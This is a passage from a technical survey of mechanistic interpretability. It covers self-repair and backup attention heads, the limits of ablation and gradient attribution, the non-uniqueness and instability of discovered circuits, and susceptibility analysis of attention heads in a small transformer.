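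Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers of the models they studied. They treat this figure as a rough guide because self-repair is difficult to express as a percentage. Normalisation probably matters less for the name movers. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors fixed, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much as before.

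The discovery also changed Rushing and Nanda's view of self-repair. They had assumed that it served a purpose, but normalisation produces it as a side effect of arithmetic. An ablation may also put a network into a state that no text could produce, and training doesn't select for sensible behaviour in such states. Much of what looks like repair could therefore be an artefact of the experiment. Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacing activations with zero, which disturbs the size of the residual stream most, and suggest freezing the normalisation or patching individual paths.

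### Opposition in the intact network

Two studies from 2026 weaken this objection by finding compensation-like behaviour without any intervention on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added.

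The team then scaled one layer's output up or down as it entered the next, and the next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which would look like repair in an ablation experiment. But this pattern was absent in two families, including GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers.

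Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that self-repair in general comes from opposition that is already present before the ablation. In the example, this alternative keeps a at 3 but sets b = −(2/3)a, so b is −2 and the output is 1. Removing a also removes the opposition, and the output falls by 1 to zero. The direct effect of a is 3 and its total effect is 1, as with the dormant backup, so a single ablation cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

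Intermediate perturbations can distinguish a steady counterweight from a dormant backup. Halving a lowers performance by 0.5 if b is a counterweight, but by 1 if b is a backup. With a counterweight, a small perturbation of a also correctly predicts the effect of removing a.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the task of classifying statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The team set these neurons to several values between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one, and measured how much other components contributed at each value. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted the responses at intermediate values left out of the fit.

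In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven counteracted the perturbation. The responses levelled off beyond the normal range of values, so the rule does not hold for arbitrarily strong perturbations.

This work also explains why ablations can be hard to compare. A neuron's activity can be put on a scale where +1 is its value for the statement in question and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. If the activity is 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one, then zero lies at −4 on the true statement's scale, far outside the natural range. Setting the neuron to zero therefore reverses its signal for the true statement and strengthens it for the false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, would remove the difference between them. Experimenters who set every neuron to zero perturb each one by a different amount, which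 they haven't chosen.

The evidence for straight lines comes mainly from one task and one position in the text, and the team chose the components for their connection to words about truth and falsity. This evidence therefore doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, perhaps because switching a neuron between two natural values disturbs the residual stream less than removing a whole head.

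### Saturated attention and misleading gradients

Testing every component by ablation takes many runs, so researchers often use *gradients* instead. A gradient is the slope of the output for an infinitely small change in a component, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. Multiplying each gradient by the size of the proposed change gives an estimate of what patching would do. In the dormant-backup example, this method would overestimate the effect of removing *a* and give *b* a score of zero.

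It can also make an important component look useless. When a head chooses between two positions, the share of attention that goes to the first is

share = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 6, the first position already gets 99.75% of the attention, and the slope is only about 0.0025. Suppose that an earlier head supplies the whole difference of 6. The gradient predicts that removing it will lower the share by 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. In fact the share falls to 50%, a change more than 30 times as large. The attention is *saturated*, like the response in Nouri's argument for measuring cells before they settle.

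Ablation can miss saturation too. If two earlier heads each supplied 6, the difference would be 12, and removing either head would leave 99.75% of the attention in place. Each head would therefore look unimportant, although removing both would reduce the share to 50%. No component changes its output to compensate, so freezing the other components' outputs would not reveal the redundancy.

### Finding the backups

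Gong and colleagues proved that scores obtained by testing one component at a time in the intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. In the terms Gross and Blüthgen used for cells, the difference is not identifiable from those measurements. To tell the two apart, the researcher makes another perturbation, removing the known heads and checking which remaining heads become more important. In the example, removing b causes no loss while a is present but a loss of 2 once a is gone, whereas removing an irrelevant component causes no loss in either case.

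The team tested several methods on the eight known backups in GPT-2 small. The score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | State of the name movers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head | Present | 0.60 |
| Gradient estimate | Present | 0.65 |
| Corrected gradient estimate | Present | 0.67 |
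| Gradient estimate | Removed | 0.77 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Present, then removed | 0.94 |

A corrected gradient estimate also scored 0.94 when the team compared its values before and after the removal. Comparing the two states therefore mattered more for finding backups than replacing gradients with ablations.

The method needs a correct starting set. When the team removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The evidence for the method is also weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, its rankings agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was 0.12.

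Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, while the results of Ahmad and colleagues suggest that at least some of the compensating heads respond continuously. The measurements are compatible, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal and contributed more as the team removed more of the name movers. If the response is continuous, slightly weakening the name movers in the intact model should already change the backups' outputs. This change would appear in a response matrix that records every later head, but not in a list of each head's effect on the answer.

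## Neural networks with enumerable or built-in circuits: is the answer unique and stable?

At least two circuits of different sizes reproduce most of GPT-2 small's performance at name prediction. Nobody can check how many others would pass the same test, because GPT-2 has too many subnetworks to try. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

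### Two ways to explain a small network

Each of these networks takes two inputs, passes them through two hidden layers of two to five neurons, and usually gives one output. The networks have no attention heads. The team trained them to compute logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

To explain such a network fully, a researcher has to give an algorithm and identify the neurons that carry out each step. One way is to find the circuit first. The team listed the subnetworks, tested each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still gave the right answer for every input. They then tried to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate, treating activity above a chosen cut-off as 1 and activity below it as 0. An interpretation passed if each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it.

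The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For XOR, one candidate is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). On inputs 0, 0, both A OR B and A AND B are 0, and on 1, 1, both are 1. The formula gives 0 in either case. But if we run it on 0, 0 and replace only the value of A OR B with its value from 1, 1, the result is 1. So if a neuron represents A OR B, copying its activity from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 0 should make the network output 1. The team repeated this swap for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs and accepted a match only if the network's output equaled the formula's every time.

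Both methods gave many answers. In one XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer, 85 circuits computed the function perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. When the team started from only two candidate formulas, 159 ways of placing them in the network passed every swap.

### Where the extra interpretations come from

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In some of them, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes NOT (A AND B), known as NAND, and another computes NOT (A OR B), known as NOR. Both feed a neuron in the second layer, which has three levels of activity:

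| Inputs | NAND neuron | NOR neuron | Second-layer neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Between 0.777 and 0.987 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.987 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | Below 0.777 |

With a cut-off of 0.987, the second-layer neuron is on only when exactly one input is 1, so it has already computed XOR. With a cut-off of 0.777, it is on unless both inputs are 1. It could be copying the NAND neuron or combining the NAND and NOR neurons with an OR gate. These interpretations differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input produces.

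An experimenter could distinguish copying from OR by forcing the two first-layer neurons into the missing combination. No perturbation would determine the cut-off, because the neuron has three levels and any single cut-off merges two of them.

Some of the explanations counted separately are also nearly the same. In the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed, with 12 placements in total. Two of the four, NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B) and NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), are the same formula written in two ways. They used the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. Other placements differ more, since either of two neurons could stand for A OR B.

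### Larger networks and different training

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the team examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

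Changes in training made some difference:

- Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations per function, up to about four functions.
- Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.
- Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of circuits.

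The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could list the circuits only in its last few small layers, where they found 3,209. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with each of these, so the whole network has either at least 3,209 circuits or none.

### Does the explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including accepting a family of explanations as long as each member predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. However, two circuits that produce the same outputs on every ordinary input may imply removing different neurons to stop a behaviour. Whether a family is good enough therefore depends on how people want to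 use it.

Another response is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a very different explanation because it has one more neuron. It might be better to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out. The circuit test above checks only whether a circuit works alone, not whether the rest of the network could also perform the task.

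Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. This would probably eliminate many candidates, though the team did not measure how many.

### Transformers with a known circuit

These results show that a network can have many valid explanations, but they don't show whether circuit-finding methods would succeed if there were only one. Researchers can test this by building a circuit into a transformer, much as Kang and colleagues built gene circuits into human cells.

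Tracr is a tool that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The correct circuit is known because it comes from the program. But most of the weights are zero, which makes these transformers very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used Tracr's transformers as templates for training more realistic ones. They trained each new transformer to meet three goals:

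1. Give the same answers as the program.
2. When an experimenter swaps in a component's activity from another input, change the answer as the program would if the matching step were swapped.
3. When an experimenter does this to a component outside the intended circuit, leave the answer unchanged.

An earlier version of this training lacked the third goal, and components outside the intended circuit sometimes performed part of the computation. After adding that goal, the team trained their main models until the models passed both kinds of swap every time on held-out inputs. The collection now has 86 transformers, and the team used 16 of them to compare five circuit-finding methods.

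ACDC was the strongest method. It removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. It clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, did poorly. A variant called EAP-IG did much better and was competitive with ACDC. It averages gradients at several points between two inputs, which reduces the problem of saturation.

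The third training goal also discourages backups, since components outside the circuit must not affect the answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find a circuit in a network trained to have only one, a restriction that ordinary language models don't have.

Newer benchmarks mostly use ordinary models, where nobody knows the correct circuit. *MIB* (2025) gives circuits separate scores for how well they perform a task and how closely they match the full model's behaviour, each combined over a range of circuit sizes (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025). In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, researchers did particularly well by combining several methods or by filtering out components whose effects were unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). These scores can show that a circuit works, but many different circuits could score equally well.

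Even when researchers know the circuit, they still have to work out what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests AI agents on this step alone. An agent receives one of 84 known circuits, mostly of the *InterpBench* kind, and has to state the role of each component.

### New data and new settings

In an ordinary language model, researchers can at least check whether a method finds the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were predicting a name, choosing a verb to match a singular or plural noun, and completing a range of years with a later year.

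They measured the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections.

The team drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and ran EAP-IG on each. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, compared with about 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap under random resampling is above 0.8, and the average here was below that.

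Changing the method's settings could matter more. On the task with years, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama that shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.09), yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs. This suggests that quite different circuits can be equally good. The low overlaps on name prediction are weaker evidence, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time, so they may differ simply because they are poor circuits.

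The strength of the perturbation mattered too. When Méloux and colleagues perturbed GPT-2's input with random noise, the circuit changed with the amount of noise. Kang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the dose in their gene circuits.

### Better scores and different wordings

Part of this instability comes from how the methods estimate importance. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one text at a time, and found that it typically varied between texts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates of this effect varied by more than their average size.

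*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, a method that reduces the error in EAP-IG. Suppose a component's activity y rises from 0 to 1 during the first tenth of the path between two inputs and then stays at 1. If its contribution to the output is y², that contribution rises by 1. EAP-IG averages the slope, 2y, over the whole path and multiplies by the change in y, which gives 1.9. This is too high because most of the average comes from the part of the path where y stays at 1. CEAP multiplies each slope by the change in activity at that point and adds the results, which gives the correct value of 1. On three tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the researchers resampled the data.

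Even with better scoring, the circuits still depended on wording. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that matched different sentence templates, with high overlap within each group and almost zero between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible.

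This seems to conflict with the high overlap after paraphrasing, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which may hide differences between individual prompts.

Training models with mostly zero weights did not solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

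### Different circuits that do the same thing

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing the words in a task but not the task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The team divided words into four bands by how often they appeared in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, a family of open language models, which gave 75 circuits.

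Some connections appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, while others appeared in only one. If the connections found only for rare words handled rare words in particular, adding them to the common core should help mainly with rare words. The team compared the gain in accuracy on a circuit's own condition with the average gain on the others:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other conditions as a share of gain on own |
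|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than repeated circuits from the same band, so frequency did affect which connections ACDC selected. But the "specific" connections helped almost as much in the other conditions, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three runs for their own condition. In the models above 70M, keeping the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only the common core. The team calls this pattern "phantom specialization".

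Repeated runs on the same band showed a similar pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a comparable result for Gemma-2-2B. The circuits overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77 when the examples changed, while the vectors calculated from them to steer the model's behaviour stayed nearly the same.

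A test that never finds real differences would also produce this result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where the computations do differ. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

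This makes the template results of Wu and colleagues harder to interpret, because they mostly compared the circuits' connections rather than testing each circuit on the other templates. They report one case in which a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones when applied to another prompt. Testing whole sets of circuits this way would show how often the differences in connections matter.

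The choice of test can also hide missing connections. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the method rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Wang and colleagues also kept whole heads when they measured the name-prediction circuit's faithfulness at 87%, so their result is better evidence for their choice of heads than for their choice of connections.

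### Shared components, varied neurons

A stable circuit could still reveal little about a task if the same parts matter for every task. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, name prediction and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units by estimated importance. A task's circuit contained the units selected in at least half of its examples.

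They measured *reuse*, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They also set a task's circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the other tasks' circuits instead. The difference is the *specificity gap*. The team used EAP-IG and another method, RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network:

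| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent from one example to the next, but performance on a task fell almost as much when another task's circuit was removed as when its own was. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. A whole MLP has many functions, so removing one is likely to harm almost any task.

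Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. In a model with 229,000 neurons, each example's circuit contains about 23,000. At the median rate, only around 900 of those would belong to the task's circuit. Removing a task's neurons harmed that task far more than others, except for name prediction, which the model could still do without its neuron circuit.

In Gemma-2-2B, features learned by a separate network were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Component circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by an average of 0.56.

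Li and Subramani point out that sharing components may be a useful property of the model rather than a failure of the method. Earlier researchers sometimes took shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm, but that inference looks weak if addition and science questions also share most of their components.

### Which differences could more perturbations remove?

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits vary: the method is unstable, several minimal circuits work equally well, or the model has several independent pathways. Each reason requires different experiments.

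More data and better estimates can reduce instability. If a connection's effect varies between texts by half its average size, averaging over 1,000 independent texts leaves a typical error below 2% of that average. This is precise enough to identify a clearly important connection, but connections close to the cut-off may still be included in some runs and excluded from others. In the Pythia models, most of the connections found in only one condition ranked near or below the cut-off by a separate measure of importance, while the common core ranked well above it. Keeping only connections that appear in most runs is therefore a sensible precaution.

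New kinds of perturbation help when two explanations disagree about an untested situation. For example, one could force the NAND and NOR neurons into their missing combination. Gross and Blüthgen studied the same problem in human pathways, where a missing perturbation left some connections undetermined. Testing a circuit on another type of input can also separate explanations that agree on the original data.

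Redundancy can leave more than one smallest circuit even after every experiment has been run. Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever component *a* or component *b* is working. Each component alone is a complete circuit, so there are two smallest circuits with nothing in common. Removing either component alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both destroys the behaviour. These experiments fully determine how the answer depends on *a* and *b*, but neither circuit is more correct than the other, so an accurate description includes both.

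The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are partly redundant in this way. The Pythia results are less clear, because removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, which suggests that the rest of the model did not contain a complete second circuit. The redundancy may instead consist of alternative connections around a shared core. Removing those alternatives separately and then together would show whether the model depends on them as substitutes.

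## A two-layer transformer: separating attention heads by their response to changes in data

Most circuit-finding methods start from a behaviour the researcher has chosen, such as predicting a name. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) did not choose a behaviour first. They estimated how each attention head would respond to small changes in the training data, such as adding some computer code or legal text, and looked for groups of heads with similar responses, much as Replogle and colleagues did with genes.

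The team used a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. Earlier researchers had trained it for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers, legal opinions and other text. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many words span several tokens. "Wavelength", for example, is "wa", "vel" and "ength". A name such as 1:6 gives a head's layer and number, both counted from zero.

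This network suited a first test because researchers already knew what several of its heads do. Some belong to an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit makes the network more likely to predict "cat" next. A previous-token head in layer 0 records, at the position of "cat", that the token before it was "the". When "the" appears again, an induction head in layer 1 uses that record to find "cat" and copy it to the output. This network's previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4, and its induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7. Baker and colleagues also count head 0:5, which attends to the current token, as part of the circuit.

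### Perturbing the data

Let q be the distribution of the original training text and q′ that of computer code. The perturbed data come from the mixture

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

so h = 0.1 replaces a tenth of the original text with code. The second distribution can also be a single token in a single context, such as "ength" after a passage ending in "wavel". Raising h then gives that one prediction slightly more weight.

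The average loss changes in the same proportion. If L(w) is the loss on the original text for a network with weights w, and L′(w) is its loss on the code, then

L_h(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

Retraining the network on every mixture would be expensive, and the results would also depend on random choices during training. Baker and colleagues instead consider a cloud of possible weights around the trained weights, w*. The probability of each w in the cloud is proportional to

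exp(−nβL_h(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours weights with low loss and the second keeps them near w*, with strengths set by nβ and γ. Adding code to the data makes weights that predict code well more probable, so the cloud shifts.

For each head, the team follows the quantity

φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

and lets only that head's weights vary. This is the rise in the loss on the original text when the head's weights move away from their trained values. Its average over the cloud, ⟨φ⟩, tends to be larger when the data constrain the head more tightly. The *susceptibility* is the rate at which this average changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ:

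χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, at h = 0

### From a derivative to a covariance

This definition seems to require a new cloud for every perturbation, but one cloud is enough. Changing the data multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), apart from a constant that keeps the total at 1. Therefore

⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩

where the averages on the right use the original data. When h is small, exp(−nβhΔL) is about 1 − nβhΔL, which gives

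⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The expression in brackets is the *covariance* of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Subtracting ⟨φ⟩ from both sides and dividing by nβh gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

For example, suppose a cloud has just two equally likely settings of the weights. In the first, φ and ΔL are both 0. In the second, φ is 2 and ΔL is 1. The average of φ is 1, the average of ΔL is 0.5, and the average of their product is 1, so the covariance is 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If nβh is 0.1, the change in the data multiplies the second setting's probability by about 0.905 relative to the first. The average of φ then falls to 2 × 0.905/1.905, or about 0.95. This drop of about 0.05 matches the formula, which gives 0.1 × 0.5. Physicists use the same relation to predict a material's response to a weak magnetic field from its fluctuations when there is no field.

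A researcher can therefore sample the weights once and use the same samples to calculate the responses to thousands of perturbations. The response to a whole dataset is the average of the responses to its tokens. Baker and colleagues checked this by estimating the dataset responses and the token averages separately. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.958 and a slope of 9.8, close to the 10 they expected because their mixtures contained 10% new data.

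The responses to individual tokens can show more than the dataset average does. On ordinary web text, the positive responses of head 0:0 added up to about 128,000 and its negative ones to about −130,000, so its average response was close to zero even though it responded to many tokens. The same token can also produce opposite responses in different contexts. On scientific papers, head 0:0 usually responded positively to "to" as an ordinary word and negatively when "to" was part of a typesetting command.

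### Sampling nearby weights

The team sampled the weights with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary training steps:

w_new = w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise

Here ε sets the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of text, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. For the token responses, the team set nβ to 30, γ to 300 and ε to 0.001, and took 100 samples from each of four runs. With these settings, a weight that had no effect on the loss would typically lie about 0.06 from its trained value.

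The team ran the sampler separately for each head, with all other weights frozen, and once more with every weight free to move. The estimate combines the two kinds of sample:

χ = ⟨φ⟩_head × ⟨ΔL⟩_all − ⟨φΔL⟩_head

The subscripts show which weights could vary. Since the averages come from different clouds, this is not quite the covariance within either one.

For a single token, ΔL is the token's loss minus the average loss. The susceptibility is negative if changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. The head then appears to help predict the token, which Baker and colleagues call *expressing* the pattern. If those changes tend to make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head is said to *suppress* the pattern.

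### One response shared by every head

Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each dataset and built one response matrix per layer. Each row is a token in its context and each column is a head, the reverse of the earlier response matrices. They standardised each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

They then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the rows. The weights in this sum are called *loadings*, and the value of the sum for a token is the token's *score*. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary. The first three components were:

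| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Heads | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All, about equally | Word endings against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 against the rest | Word endings against repeated sequences |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Includes 0:7, 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5 | Closing brackets, among others |

The first component shows how similar the heads' responses are. In layer 1 it explains 99.14% of the variance, which, with eight standardised columns and equal loadings, implies a correlation of about 0.99 between any two heads. In layer 0 the correlation is about 0.95. Baker and colleagues connect this component with word segmentation because it separates the beginnings of words from their ends.

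The method of estimation may explain part of this similarity. The formula for χ can be rewritten as

χ = −Cov_head(φ, ΔL) + ⟨φ⟩_head × (⟨ΔL⟩_all − ⟨ΔL⟩_head)

The last bracket is the rise in a token's loss, relative to the average, when the whole network is disturbed, minus the same quantity when only one head is disturbed. Disturbing the whole network usually raises the loss much more, so this difference should be nearly the same for every head. It should be largest for tokens that the network normally predicts well from context, such as the end of "wavelength", because their loss has the most room to rise. These tokens also have high scores on the first component.

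This affects what the signs mean. Suppose that φ averages 0.1 for a head and its covariance with a token's ΔL is 0.005, so the head helps to predict the token. If the bracket is 0.3, then χ = −0.005 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.025, and the head seems to suppress the token. Something like this may happen with the induction heads. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that the unstandardised responses to repeated sequences are all positive and differ between heads only in size. Read literally, positive responses would mean that the induction heads suppress the sequences they are known to continue. It is therefore safer to read the signs as comparisons between heads. Calculating the two terms separately would show how much of the first component comes from the shared term.

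### The induction circuit in the second component

The second component consists of differences between heads, so a response they all share affects it less. In both layers, the heads with positive loadings were exactly those in the induction circuit. Word endings were common among the tokens with the most positive scores, and *induction patterns* were common among those with the most negative scores. The team counted a token as an induction pattern if it completed a token pair that had already appeared in the text and was not common in general.

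A positive loading times a negative score gives a negative response, which the team interprets as expression. On this reading, the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences and the other heads suppress them, with the roles reversed for word endings.

This match between a component and a known circuit is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a random division would match the labels in one layer less than 1% of the time. Baker and colleagues found the same match in all four networks they examined, which had the same design but different random starting points. Different heads had taken on the roles in each network. The second, for example, had only one induction head, 1:0.

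The third component is harder to interpret. Ablation had already linked three of its heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) to closing brackets, but the role of head 1:4 is unclear, and the component also involves other kinds of token. It barely stands out in layer 1, where it explains 0.11% of the variance, compared with an average of about 0.07% for the remaining five components.

### Where the labels come from

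The comparison depends on the head labels, which come from an earlier study of the same network, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024). The paper identified previous-token and current-token heads by where they attend, and induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences. It called the rest *multigram heads* because ablating them mainly harmed the prediction of common token sequences. None of these tests uses susceptibilities, so the labels' agreement with the second component is independent evidence.

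The 2024 study had also tracked each head's *local learning coefficient*, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights and is estimated from the average of φ. During training, the coefficient followed similar curves in heads of the same type. Susceptibilities measure how a nearly identical quantity changes with the data, so there was already reason to expect them to separate the types. The newer method also links each group of heads to the tokens that distinguish it.

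For individual tokens, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility and the change in loss after its ablation, and no clear relation between its susceptibility and its direct effect on the logits. They take the first result as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information. It also means that a researcher who knows a head "expresses" a token cannot predict from this how removing the head would change the loss on that token.

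### How stable are the components?

Baker and colleagues drew ten new sets of tokens and found that the components changed little, so the result does not depend on which tokens they picked. This check does not test the sampling of the weights, which is the more doubtful step. They acknowledge that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined this problem in Pythia-1B, a much larger model. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to preserve the predictions produced samples that reflected only the pull and not the loss. The covariance formula holds for a cloud of any width, because it only requires the change in the data to be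 small. But a wide cloud may consist largely of networks that no longer work like the trained one, and their responses may reveal little about the trained network's heads.

Ji and colleagues also made measurements that stayed within a region where the predictions hardly changed. They estimated the local learning coefficient of 144 attention heads and MLPs on a bracket-matching task and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from ablation. The correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. These measurements also did not detect redundancy. During training, the sum of a related sensitivity measure over the eight first-layer heads correlated with the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Susceptibilities are also measured by disturbing one head at a time, so they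 may miss backups for the same reason.

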